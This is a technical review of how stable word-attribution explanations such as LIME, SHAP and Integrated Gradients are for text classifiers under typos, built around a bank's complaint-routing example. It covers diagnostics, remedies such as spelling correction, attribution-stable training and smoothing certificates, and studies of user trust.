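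Developers have found that access to token probabilities can be unreliable even with reasoning switched off. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reports that GPT-5.4 had started to work while its smaller version still failed. Leave-one-out can use the chosen token's probability as long as the label stays the same. When deleting a word changes the label, as happens with the words that matter most, the original label's probability is missing.

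Anthropic's Claude models offer even less through the interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities. The interface also rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, so testers of these models can't set it to 0, as Zhang and colleagues did, to keep random variation out of the answers.

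Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a new way for developers to see how confident Gemini was in each choice. When J_Kvt asked why they had stopped appearing, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a reply on Google's developer forum said that their absence from the 3.X models was intended. They still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

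Without probabilities, a tester can estimate them by asking for the label many times and counting the answers, but this takes many calls. In the bank's message, the flag's probability was 0.62 without "threatened" and 0.66 without "refund". Telling these two apart with 95% confidence takes about 1,100 answers for each version of the text, or more than 16,000 calls to explain one 14-word message. Those calls would cost about $100 at the token prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, assuming 100 input and 100 output tokens per call. If the model is so confident that it gives the same label every time, every word again gets a score of zero.

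Measuring a word's importance by deleting it would be difficult with reasoning models even if they provided every probability. These models generate their reasoning before the label, and by then the reasoning has usually determined the label. The label's probability may therefore be close to 1 whichever word is deleted, even if the deletion changed the reasoning a great deal.

Open-weight models avoid most of these restrictions. Ollama offers log-probabilities for the models it runs, and its *Commit graph* dates this feature to November 2025. Software that gives direct access to the model's raw scores is better, because those scores cover every label and not just the 20 most likely tokens. The bank can therefore run this test on a Llama or Qwen classifier it hosts itself, but the result wouldn't show how a commercial model's explanations behave.

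## Deciding whether a changed explanation is a fault

When a typo changes which word the explanation ranks highest, the explainer may be at fault, or the classifier may now rely on a different word, in which case the new explanation is correct.

### The objection to stability as a goal

Researchers often call an explainer unreliable when similar texts with the same label get different attribution scores. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that such tests don't rule out a change in the model's reasoning. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, because on a two-label task even a classifier that guessed at random would give two texts the same label half the time.

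Perfect stability is also easy to achieve. An explainer that always highlights the first word has a flip rate of zero as long as the noise leaves that word in place, but its highlights are worthless.

Ju and colleagues tested how far a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same. They built a classifier in which one part picks about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence and another chooses the label from those words alone. An automated search then replaced 10% of the words in each sentence with synonyms, trying to minimize the overlap between the words picked before and after the change while keeping the label the same. For 31.8% of the sentences, it found a version with no overlap, even with synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% of the words replaced, the share was 50.5%.

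These figures measure how often such a change is possible and don't estimate how often ordinary noise causes one. The selected words also don't account for the whole decision, because the part of the model that selects them uses the entire sentence. Still, the experiment makes it hard to assume that a classifier's reasoning stayed the same just because its label did.

### Why users still need a consistent reason

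Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that stability matters to the extent that people want an explanation to reflect real patterns in the world. People often take an explanation as a justification, especially when a company refuses them something. A customer denied a higher credit limit expects the reason to rest on something real, such as their repayment history. Hancox-Li's main concern is that equally accurate models can produce different explanations for the same decision. A typo creates a similar problem within one model. Misspelling "received" doesn't change what a customer is complaining about, so it shouldn't decide which department handles the complaint.

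The objection and this reply are compatible, because whether the explainer is to blame is a separate question from whether a reviewer can act on the highlight. If the classifier really switches from relying on "threatened" to relying on "refund", the screen should show both words or warn that the reason depends on the spelling. Forcing the explainer to keep highlighting "threatened" would hide the problem.

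Stability can matter to developers too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggested that someone debugging a model may want to see erratic influences. Hancox-Li replied that explanations that show them help a developer check the model's calculations but are a poor guide to improving it. For example, if "refund" ranks as the most influential word only when another word is misspelt, collecting more refund complaints would probably not improve the model.

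### Comparing the change in the explanation with the change in the model

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a Lipschitz-style ratio that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For inputs that can't change in tiny steps, they suggest a weaker version that searches a finite set of nearby examples. For text, these can be noisy copies, with the number of edited characters as the distance. No value of the ratio is ideal in itself, so it is useful mainly for comparing explainers on the same texts, with their scores on the same scale.

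Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, point out that this ratio assumes the model behaves alike on similar inputs. They argue that explanations should differ when the model's behaviour does. Their three measures divide the percentage change in the scores by different quantities *D*:

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\rVert}{\max(D,\,\epsilon_{\min})}$$

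$$D_{\text{input}}=\left\lVert\frac{x-x'}{x}\right\rVert,\qquad D_{\text{repr}}=\left\lVert\frac{H(x)-H(x')}{H(x)}\right\rVert,\qquad D_{\text{output}}=\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert$$

Here *H* is an internal vector of the model and *z* is its list of raw label scores. The divisions inside the norms are entry by entry, and the small constant ε<sub>min</sub> prevents division by zero. Only copies with the same label as the original are included, and higher values mean less stability.

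| Measure | What it needs | Difficulty on text |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-style ratio | A distance between texts | One edited letter may matter far more than another |
| Relative input stability | Token embeddings | A typo can change the number of tokens, so the entries no longer line up |
| Relative representation stability | The model's internal vectors | BERT's marker vector has a fixed length, but it can change in ways that don't affect the label |
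| Relative output stability | Raw label scores | The output can stay the same while the model relies on different words |

Agarwal and colleagues tested these measures only on tabular data. On text, the percentage change can be misleadingly large because most words score close to zero. In the bank's message, the leave-one-out scores of "threatened" and "refund" are 0.23 and 0.28 in the correct version and 0.29 and 0.25 in the misspelt one. Relative to the correct version, the changes are 26% and −11%, with a combined size of 0.28. The flag's log-odds differ by 0.27, so relative output stability for this pair is about 1.0. Suppose "today" also has a score of 0.001 in the correct version and 0.011 in the misspelt one. That difference is too small for a reviewer to notice, but it is a change of 1,000% and raises the measure to about 37. It is safer to divide the total change in the scores by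 their total size, ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x′*)‖ / ‖*e*(*x*)‖.

Relative output stability can also penalise a correct explanation. In the hotel review with a misspelt "awful", the model's output stayed at 0.9 while the correct scores changed a lot. The measure would divide this large change by a near-zero change in output, and the result would indicate extreme instability. Relative representation stability would be fairer if the typo changed the model's internal vector. But none of these measures tests faithfulness, so an explainer that gives the first word a score of 1 and every other word zero would get a near-perfect result on any of them if entries that are zero in both explanations count as unchanged.

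### Diagnosing a changed top word

The tester should first check that the edit preserved the meaning and the label, and that the program matched the words correctly. The diagnosis then has four steps:

1. Run the explainer about ten times on each version with different seeds, and average the scores. If the same word clearly leads both averages, the change came from sampling.
2. Compare the top two averages. If the gap is smaller than a chosen margin in both versions, the words are nearly tied.
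3. Delete each of the two words from both versions and record the four falls in probability. If the larger fall switches from one word to the other, as the highlight did, the model's response changed.
4. If the larger fall stays with the original word, suspect the explainer.

The invented cases below use the bank's message and a margin of 0.03. Each pair of numbers gives "threatened" first and "refund" second. In every case, "threatened" ranked highest in the first run on the clean text, and "refund" ranked highest in the first run on the noisy text.

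| Cause | Average scores, clean | Average scores, noisy | Falls, clean | Falls, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.29, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.25 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Near-tie | 0.27, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.27 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Model | 0.30, 0.18 | 0.10, 0.31 | 0.28, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.30 |
| Explainer | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.27, 0.19 |

In the sampling case, LIME ranked "refund" first in one noisy run by chance, but "threatened" scores 0.04 higher on average in both versions. More samples would solve this problem but wouldn't help with the near-tie, where the gap is only 0.01.

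In the model case, the customer misspelt "threatened" and the classifier barely recognised it. Deleting the misspelt word lowers the classifier's output by only 0.09, so the new highlight is right and the weakness is in the classifier. In the explainer case, deleting "threatned" lowers the output almost as much as deleting the correct spelling. The explainer, Integrated Gradients, scored the word in three pieces, and the tester's software averaged those scores. Adding them instead restores the word's score of 0.30, which confirms that averaging caused the change.

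Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to tell whether repeated runs separate two words. They ran each explainer 50 times per example on tabular data and measured how much the score distributions of different features overlapped. Their distance *d* is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If both are normal with standard deviation σ and their averages differ by Δ, then

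$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the gap of 0.04 in the sampling case gives a distance of 0.66, and the gap of 0.01 in the near-tie gives 0.23. Conti and colleagues call an explanation *k*-stable when *k* is the largest number of top features that all stay at least a chosen distance apart. At a threshold of 0.5, the top two words pass in the sampling case and fail in the near-tie.

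This measure detects only ties that sampling can break. A deterministic explainer gives any two unequal scores a distance of 1, however close they are, so the tester still needs a margin. The tester can set the margin by measuring how much a typo in an unimportant word usually changes the scores.

Running LIME ten times on each version takes 100,000 queries at the default setting, while the deletion checks take six, including one for each full text. A tester who can't run that many queries could check deletions for every changed top word and repeat the explainer for only a sample of them.

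### How far to trust the deletion check

Deleting one word at a time understates the importance of redundant words, so LIME and SHAP scores can differ from the deletion results without being wrong. The tester should therefore also delete the two redundant words together, and leave the cause undetermined if the results conflict.

Ju and colleagues raise the broader problem that a deletion test is itself an attribution method. In their experiments on BERT, each of three explainers came first when the test matched its own way of removing words: leave-one-out when the test deleted words, an explainer that considers likely replacement words when the test replaced them, and one that hides words with padding when the test used padding. If the original explainer was leave-one-out, deleting the top words only repeats its calculation, so the tester will always blame the model at step 3. The tester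 then needs another kind of removal, such as a mask placeholder, and should blame the model only if both kinds give the same result.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone changes the input. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked text during training. BERT was pretrained on masked text, so masking a word may be a fairer test for it than deleting the word, although fine-tuning usually doesn't include masks.

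Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, propose two tests that keep every word position filled. Their sensitivity test adds noise to the embeddings of the top-ranked words and finds the smallest amount that changes the label. If a small amount is enough, the explainer has found words that matter. Their stability test searches for synonym swaps that change the word ranking most while barely changing the model's output. These are some of the results for BERT:

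| Explainer | Fall after removing top words, film reviews | Noise needed to change label, film reviews | Rank correlation after swaps, film reviews | Rank correlation after swaps, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out with a placeholder | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 | 0.662 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0.793 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 | 0.798 |
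| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 | −0.254 |

LIME did best when the test removed words. This fits Ju and colleagues' objection, because LIME learns from texts with missing words. VaPGD, which Yin and colleagues designed, did best on sensitivity, but it searches the embeddings with the same kind of attack that the test uses.

Sampling error may account for much of LIME's low stability on Yelp, where its correlation was 0.002. Random scores would average a correlation of about 0 in an ordinary comparison, but they got −0.254 here because the search keeps whichever version disagrees most with the original. The search can also lower LIME's correlation by selecting versions where sampling error increases the disagreement. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether low stability comes from the model or the explainer.

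### Instability as a warning about the model

If the model often causes the change, an unstable explanation might be a useful warning. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to separate the model's effect from the explainer's by adding noise to the classifier's output probabilities instead of its input. Word rankings from LIME and two Shapley methods stayed almost the same, but they changed clearly when the noise was added to the word embeddings. They conclude that the model is the more likely source of instability.

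The design may have made this result inevitable. Their formula adds one noise value ε per label and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

$$\tilde P(\hat y)=\frac{P(\hat y)+\varepsilon_{\hat y}}{1+\sum_j \varepsilon_j}$$

If the paper used the same noise values for every shortened version of a text, all the text's probabilities were shifted and scaled by the same amounts. This multiplies every LIME score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same if that number is positive. The paper doesn't make clear whether new noise was drawn for each shortened version.

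A mathematical result gives better support. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast explanations can change for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. If *G* is the model's largest gradient and σ the spread of the noise these explainers add, then

$$\lVert e(x)-e(x')\rVert\le\frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

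If the attribution scores have no sampling error, a large jump in the explanation means that the model's output changes steeply somewhere, but this doesn't necessarily make the model wrong.

A warning that an explanation has changed is useful only if it is more common when the classifier makes mistakes. Marjanović and colleagues' results suggest some connection, since noise that lowered accuracy more also tended to change explanations more. Most warnings could still be false. Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 messages, and a typo changes the top word in 30% of the mislabelled messages and 14% of the others. The bank would get 156 warnings, but only 30 of them (19%) would be for mislabelled messages. It should check whether a low label probability finds the same mistakes with less computation.

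### Faithfulness of word scores for LLMs

LLM explanations can also be stable without being faithful. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a made-up password in irrelevant text and asked Llama 2 7B to repeat it. They measured how much of the total attribution went to the instructions, the password sentence and the question. With several widely used explainers, more than half went to the irrelevant text even in short prompts, and that share could exceed 90% in prompts of 10,000 tokens.

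Much of the attribution went to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". Typos rarely affect such short words, so an explanation that highlights them could look very stable. However, the share of attribution given to irrelevant tokens may exaggerate the problem for a screen that shows only the top word. If 4,000 irrelevant tokens score 0.0002 each, they take 80% of the total, but a password token with a score of 0.05 still ranks first. The experiment also used an older model and a retrieval task rather than classification.

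Other work doesn't identify an explainer that is reliable for all LLM tasks. *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) tested whether explainers could find the most informative example in a prompt. Deleting parts of the input often worked better than Integrated Gradients, as did measuring the size of the gradient, but results varied across tasks and models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compared explainers on six LLMs but used only seven prompts. Its tests include deletion, so Ju and colleagues' objection applies there too.

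A bank can adapt the password test to its own classifier. It could add "your agent threatened me" to messages that the classifier doesn't flag, and keep those that it then flags. The explanation's top-ranked word should usually come from the added sentence, before and after a typo is introduced elsewhere in the message. An explainer that always highlights the first word would fail this test whenever the added sentence comes later.

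## Ways to make explanations steadier and what each costs

A bank that finds its highlights unstable can change the explainer's settings, the text, the classifier or how it displays the scores. Changing the settings takes the least effort, and retraining the classifier takes the most. Published tests of these remedies measure accuracy, agreement between repeated runs or resistance to word substitutions. They don't measure how much a typo changes the word scores with and without the remedy, so the bank has to test that on its own messages.

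### More samples and fixed seeds

Drawing more samples makes repeated runs of LIME or Kernel SHAP agree more closely, but running time grows roughly in proportion. Shapley Value Sampling, another way to estimate Shapley values, may use that time better. It adds the words one at a time in random order and records how much each one changes the output. On Yelp reviews, Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between runs of Shapley Value Sampling with 25 random orders, compared with 0.63 for Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples. Shapley Value Sampling took 184 seconds per review, compared with 123 for Kernel SHAP. However, its runs shared slightly fewer of their top five words (3.4 against 3.7), so a screen that shows only those words may not benefit.

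Switching from LIME to SHAP may also help. When Conti and colleagues ran both methods repeatedly on tabular data, SHAP's top ranks were generally more stable than LIME's. The Partition SHAP variant has no sampling error.

Testers can't work out from theory how many samples are enough in practice. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the samples increase, and notes that essentially the same result holds for text. The number of samples the proof requires grows with *d*<sup>7</sup> and e<sup>4/ν²</sup>, where *d* is the number of features and ν is LIME's width setting. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10<sup>27</sup>. In *GLIME* (2023), the bound on LIME's sample count grows more than 16-fold with each extra feature. Far fewer samples may be enough, so testers have to find the number by repeating runs.

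A fixed random seed hides this variation without removing it. In the earlier example, "refund" wrongly ranked first in 17% of runs, and a fixed seed could produce that wrong ranking every time the message is explained. The seed is still worth storing, because an auditor can then reproduce what the reviewer saw.

Yang and colleagues also trained a BERT model to predict word scores from the text, using scores from 25 random orders as training data. It takes less than 50 milliseconds and gives the same scores every time. They report high accuracy with as few as 5,000 training texts. Preparing that many at 184 seconds each takes about 255 hours on one GPU, and the bank would have to repeat the work for each new classifier. The predictor also doesn't run the classifier on the message it is explaining. If a typo stops "threatened" from affecting the classifier's output, the predictor may still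 score the word highly because it mattered in similar messages, which would make the explanation steady but wrong.

### Versions of LIME that estimate their own error

*S-LIME* chooses the number of samples automatically. It selects features one at a time and, before accepting one, tests whether it would still beat the runner-up in a fresh set of samples. If the test's p-value *p* is above the chosen threshold α, the method raises the number of samples from *n* to

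$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where *Z<sub>p</sub>* is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *p*. With α = 0.05 and *p* = 0.20, 1,000 samples become about 3,800. The table shows the average overlap of the top five features across 20 runs.

| Data | LIME, 1,000 samples | S-LIME | S-LIME's sample limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one case | 0.59 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
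| Sepsis prediction, first patient | 0.26 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Sepsis prediction, second patient | 0.18 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

LIME might have done as well with the same number of samples, so the table doesn't show how much the stopping rule contributes. The rule also needs many more samples when two words have nearly equal scores. Suppose 5,000 samples give each word score in the bank's message a standard deviation of 0.03. The same test, applied to these scores, would need about 30,000 samples to separate words 0.04 apart and about 490,000 for words 0.01 apart. In such cases, S-LIME stops at its sample limit and returns a list that may still vary.

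*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which put a range around each score. The score at the centre matches LIME's or Kernel SHAP's if the samples and weights are the same, so the range alone doesn't make the explanation steadier, but it does show how far to trust the ranking. BayesLIME's 95% ranges from 100 samples contained the score from 10,000 samples between 91% and 97% of the time.

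The method also estimates how many more samples, *G*, a user needs after an initial *S*:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2}-S$$

Here *s*² is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average sample weight, *W* is the acceptable distance from a score to the end of its range, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Halving *W* quadruples the total number of samples. On images of handwritten digits, the estimates ran from 200 to 20,000 samples, depending on the image and the required precision. Using the same number of samples for every message therefore wastes queries on some and leaves others imprecise.

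Slack and colleagues reduced the computation needed by choosing samples whose outcome the linear model was least sure of. With this addition, explanations were 53% more stable on average when the input changed slightly. *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning* takes a similar approach, choosing the samples that should reveal most about the scores. The published tests of all these methods use tables, hospital records or images, not text. The methods' ranges also don't cover typos. A narrow range around the score of "refund" means another run would give a similar score for the same message, but a misspelling could still change the score.

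### Correcting the spelling first

If a spelling corrector turns a misspelt message into exactly the clean one, a deterministic explainer gives both versions the same scores. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) describes a corrector that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between, so "recieved" and "received" have the same representation. The corrector then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word.

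They tested it on film-review sentences by trying single-letter edits inside longer words until one made the classifier wrong. These are BERT's accuracies:

| Protection | No edit | One chosen edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% |
| Extra training on random edits | 90.2% | 41.0% |
| Extra training on harmful edits | 89.6% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary spellchecker | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| New corrector, unknown words left alone | 89.8% | 68.0% |
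| New corrector, unknown words replaced with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% |

Replacing unknown words with "a" gave the best protection because it left an attacker fewer ways to alter the input. It is a bad choice for explanations, since an unfamiliar surname or product name would be removed before the text reached the classifier. On a task of judging whether two sentences have the same meaning, the replacement lowered BERT's accuracy on unedited text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0%.

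An ordinary stability test can miss this damage. If the corrector changes a customer's name in both the clean and the misspelt copy, the explanations match even though both describe text the customer didn't write. Correction can also remove evidence, such as by turning the disguised insult "h0e" into something harmless. The bank should therefore count how often the corrector alters names, slang and correctly spelled words in real messages.

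The classifier also has to receive the corrected text. Otherwise, the explanation will describe a decision the classifier did not make. The simplest approach is to correct the message once and then delete words from the corrected version. Correcting every shortened version separately would include the corrector's influence in the explanation, but a corrector that relies on context might correct the same typo differently in each version. The screen should highlight the word as the customer typed it and show the correction beside it.

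Pruthi and colleagues' corrector is a small model from 2019. A current language model would probably recognise more words, but it might also reword the message.

### Changing the classifier

Training the classifier on misspelt examples should help it recognise words with typos. In the earlier hotel review, if training raised recognition of the misspelt "awful" from 0.5 to 0.9, the leave-one-out score of "dirty" would fall from 0.4 to 0.08, much closer to its clean-text value of 0.

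Pruthi and colleagues' results don't settle whether training works this well. Extra training hardly helped against the most harmful edit, and training on random edits made BERT slightly worse. A classifier could still improve on ordinary typos, which rarely do as much harm as the worst edits. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* also describes training methods that use no misspelt examples and build the most damaging disturbance into the training objective. Either kind of retraining can also change the explanations of clean messages, so the bank needs a new baseline afterwards.

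Models that read characters or bytes avoid the sudden change from one token to several when a word is misspelled. But they also receive a different input for every misspelling, whereas an older word-based model treats most misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, one deliberately chosen edit lowered a character-based model's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6% and a word-based model's from 79.2% to 58.6%. Both were small recurrent networks, so the result may not apply to newer byte-level models. With character or byte models, gradient-based explainers also have to combine more scores per word, one for each character or byte.

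A more direct approach is to train for stable attributions. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, search for an edited text *x′* that changes the word scores or increases the classifier's error. They then train the classifier to minimise

$$(1-\delta)\,L(x')+\delta\,d\big(e(x'),e(x)\big)$$

where *L* is the classification error, *d* is the distance between the two explanations, and δ sets the balance. The table gives the cosine similarity of Integrated Gradients scores before and after edits chosen to disturb them.

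| Training | Cancer research abstracts | Drug reviews | Hospital discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| On edits that increase classification error | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| For stable attributions | 0.65 | 0.86 | Not reported |

The improvement carried over to other explainers. On drug reviews, the similarity for DeepLIFT rose from 0.25 to 0.77. But the edits are word substitutions. The same kind of search also produced the training and test examples, so a different search might still find edits that change the explanations.

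Some substitutions also change the meaning, as when "sexual dysfunction" became "nerve dysfunction" in one drug review. Training the classifier to keep its explanation the same after such edits may teach it to ignore real differences. Ivankay and colleagues didn't test whether the steadier explanations were faithful. The training also needs an explainer with usable gradients, which rules out LIME, and enough memory to hold several passes through the network. The team used four A100 GPUs and describes computing power as a bottleneck. Moving to a larger model is another option, but the evidence that it steadies explanations is weak.

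### Averaging, phrases and near-ties

Averaging works well against sampling error. *The best way to select features?* (Man and Chan, 2020) found that averaging more runs on random forests reduced variation but did not eliminate it. The explainers also did not necessarily select the same features.

Another remedy is to make *m* copies of a message with small typos, explain each one, match the words across copies and average their scores. This takes *m* times as much computation, and it won't remove the effect of a typo the customer made, because every copy still contains it. The copies therefore have to include some with corrected spellings.

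Averaging the scores from the clean and misspelt versions of a message may produce an explanation that fits neither. Suppose "threatened" and "refund" score 0.30 and 0.18 in the clean message, but 0.10 and 0.31 when "threatened" is misspelt. The averages are 0.20 and 0.245, so the screen would show "refund" as the main reason for both versions. The explanation is steady, but it is wrong for the clean message, where "threatened" scored higher.

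Scoring phrases instead of single words gives the explainer fewer parts to compare. The bank's 14-word message could become six units: "I never received the refund", "and", "your agent", "threatened", "to close my account" and "today". Exact Shapley values then need 64 combinations of units instead of 16,384 combinations of words. But the reviewer can no longer see which word within a phrase mattered, and the program that finds phrases may divide a sentence differently when it contains a typo. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, note that phrase- and syntax-based methods typically need extra linguistic resources.

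When the top words nearly tie, the screen can highlight every word whose score is within a set margin of the highest. With a margin of 0.03, it would highlight both "refund" and "late" in the online shop's complaint, before and after the typo. Near-ties may be common. In tests on tabular data, *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* could not verify the single top feature on more than 25% of inputs at the 5% significance level.

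A margin moves the instability to the edge of the list, where a word 0.029 below the top score is shown but one 0.031 below is not. A wide margin also makes stability too easy to achieve, because the selection can't change if every word is highlighted. The bank should therefore report the average number of words shown.

### Filling the gaps with fluent text

LIME-LLM avoids the broken sentences that LIME produces by using a large language model to fill the gaps. The language model keeps some of the original words and replaces the others, producing ten versions that should preserve the label and ten that should change it. A linear model then turns the classifier's responses into word scores.

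Mihaila and colleagues tested whether the highest-scored words were those that people had marked as important. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. On 50 film-review sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 and LIME 0.510. On 50 ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.598 and LIME 0.255. LIME's second score is far below chance, which may point to a problem with the comparison, such as the sign of LIME's scores. The results measure plausibility, and the paper doesn't compare explanations before and after typos.

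The language model's own associations may also influence the result. Because its instructions name the label to produce and the method deliberately hides words likely to be important, the model may replace words it associates with a label, whether or not the classifier relies on them. It might also correct a typo that it should have kept. With only 20 samples, a text of more than 20 words has more scores than samples, so the scores depend heavily on how the linear fit penalises large values.

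Each explanation took about 23 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5, including one call that used about 2,650 tokens. LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text, produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because safety filters kept its language model from paraphrasing them. A bank that explains how abusive messages are classified should check for such refusals.

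### What a certificate guarantees

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually doesn't cover the effect of typos on word scores. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) treats an explanation as a set of selected words and defines it as stable if the classifier gives the same label to those words alone as it does when other words are added.

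To prove this, they replace the classifier with a smoothed one. It averages the original classifier's outputs over versions of the text that keep each word with probability λ. Hiding or revealing one word can then change a label's probability by at most λ. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the smoothed probabilities of the two likeliest labels, the label stays the same for changes of up to

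$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

words. When the probabilities come from the selected words alone, the guarantee covers revealing up to *r* more words. When they come from the full text, it covers hiding up to *r* of the unselected ones.

With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 and λ = 1/4, *r* is 1.6, so the guarantee covers one word. Lowering λ to 1/8 would extend it to three words if the probabilities stayed the same, but the classifier would then receive, on average, fewer than two of the bank message's 14 words at a time. Accuracy falls as λ does, although RoBERTa's fell less than an older image model's. Xue and colleagues compute the average exactly with 64 queries, so a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples would take 320,000 queries.

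Smoothing also limits a typo's effect on the label. If the program hides whole words, the clean and misspelt texts are identical whenever the misspelt word is hidden. One misspelt word can therefore change the smoothed probability by at most λ, and the example above with λ = 1/4 would keep its label after a typo in any one word. This limit doesn't hold if the typo merges or splits words, and the top-scored word can still change.

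Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask how often the label survives when up to *r* randomly chosen words are added to the selected ones. Their method needs no smoothing and works with any classifier. To estimate the rate within ε, with probability at least 1 − η, it takes

$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random samples. An error of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence takes 185. They tested five ways of selecting words, one of them random, on RoBERTa classifiers for tweets. The results were harder to tell apart than on images, so a high rate on text may reveal little about the quality of the explainer.

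The sampling formula also works for typos. The bank can make 185 independent noisy copies of one message and count how often the top word stays the same, which estimates that rate to within 0.10. The guarantee applies to the average over typos from that noise program, so a rare typo could still change the highlight.

### From cause to remedy

The bank should deal with sampling error first, which can make the other causes hard to recognise. It should then rerun the stability test on messages it didn't use to choose the remedy.

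| Diagnosed cause | What to try | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | More samples, or a deterministic explainer | Different seeds give the same top word |
| Near-tie | Show all the words within a margin | The screen doesn't highlight too many words |
| The classifier doesn't recognise a misspelt word | Spelling correction, then training on realistic noise | Names and slang survive, and accuracy on clean text holds |
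| The explainer combines the scores of word pieces badly | Add the scores, or delete whole words | Deleting the word has the effect its score suggests |
| Redundant words make different tests disagree | SHAP, or scores for phrases | Deleting the words together gives a consistent result |
| Someone chooses edits to mislead reviewers | Spelling correction, or training for stable attributions | A different search for harmful edits also fails |
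| The edit changed the meaning | Leave the explainer alone and remove the pair from the test | A reader agrees that the meaning changed |

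## What unstable explanations do to users' trust, and what the law asks

If the bank's screen highlights "refund" and the reviewer sends the message to the payments desk, the reviewer has relied on the highlight. Researchers distinguish this reliance from stated trust, which they measure by asking people how much they trust a system. Neither shows whether the system deserves that trust.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 283 participants each predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. When a wrong suggestion contradicted their first choice, participants switched to it in 34% of cases, which is overtrust. When a correct suggestion contradicted their first choice, they switched in 48% of cases and kept their wrong answer in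 the other 52%, which is undertrust.

An explanation can increase reliance without helping people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Participants with no experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences switched to the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. A highlight that moves from "threatened" to "refund" after a typo carries a similar risk, because the reviewer may find the new highlight as convincing as the old one.

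### Stable and unstable charts

In *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues directly tested how stability affects trust, but with tabular data. They recruited 30 participants through their own social networks and asked them to predict school students' grades from ten facts, such as study time and absences. A LIME chart showed how much each fact mattered. The researchers then made two small changes to the student's record, one after the other, and updated the chart each time. The weights barely changed in the stable condition but changed a lot in the unstable one. The researchers simulated these changes, so the charts don't show how much LIME's weights would have changed.

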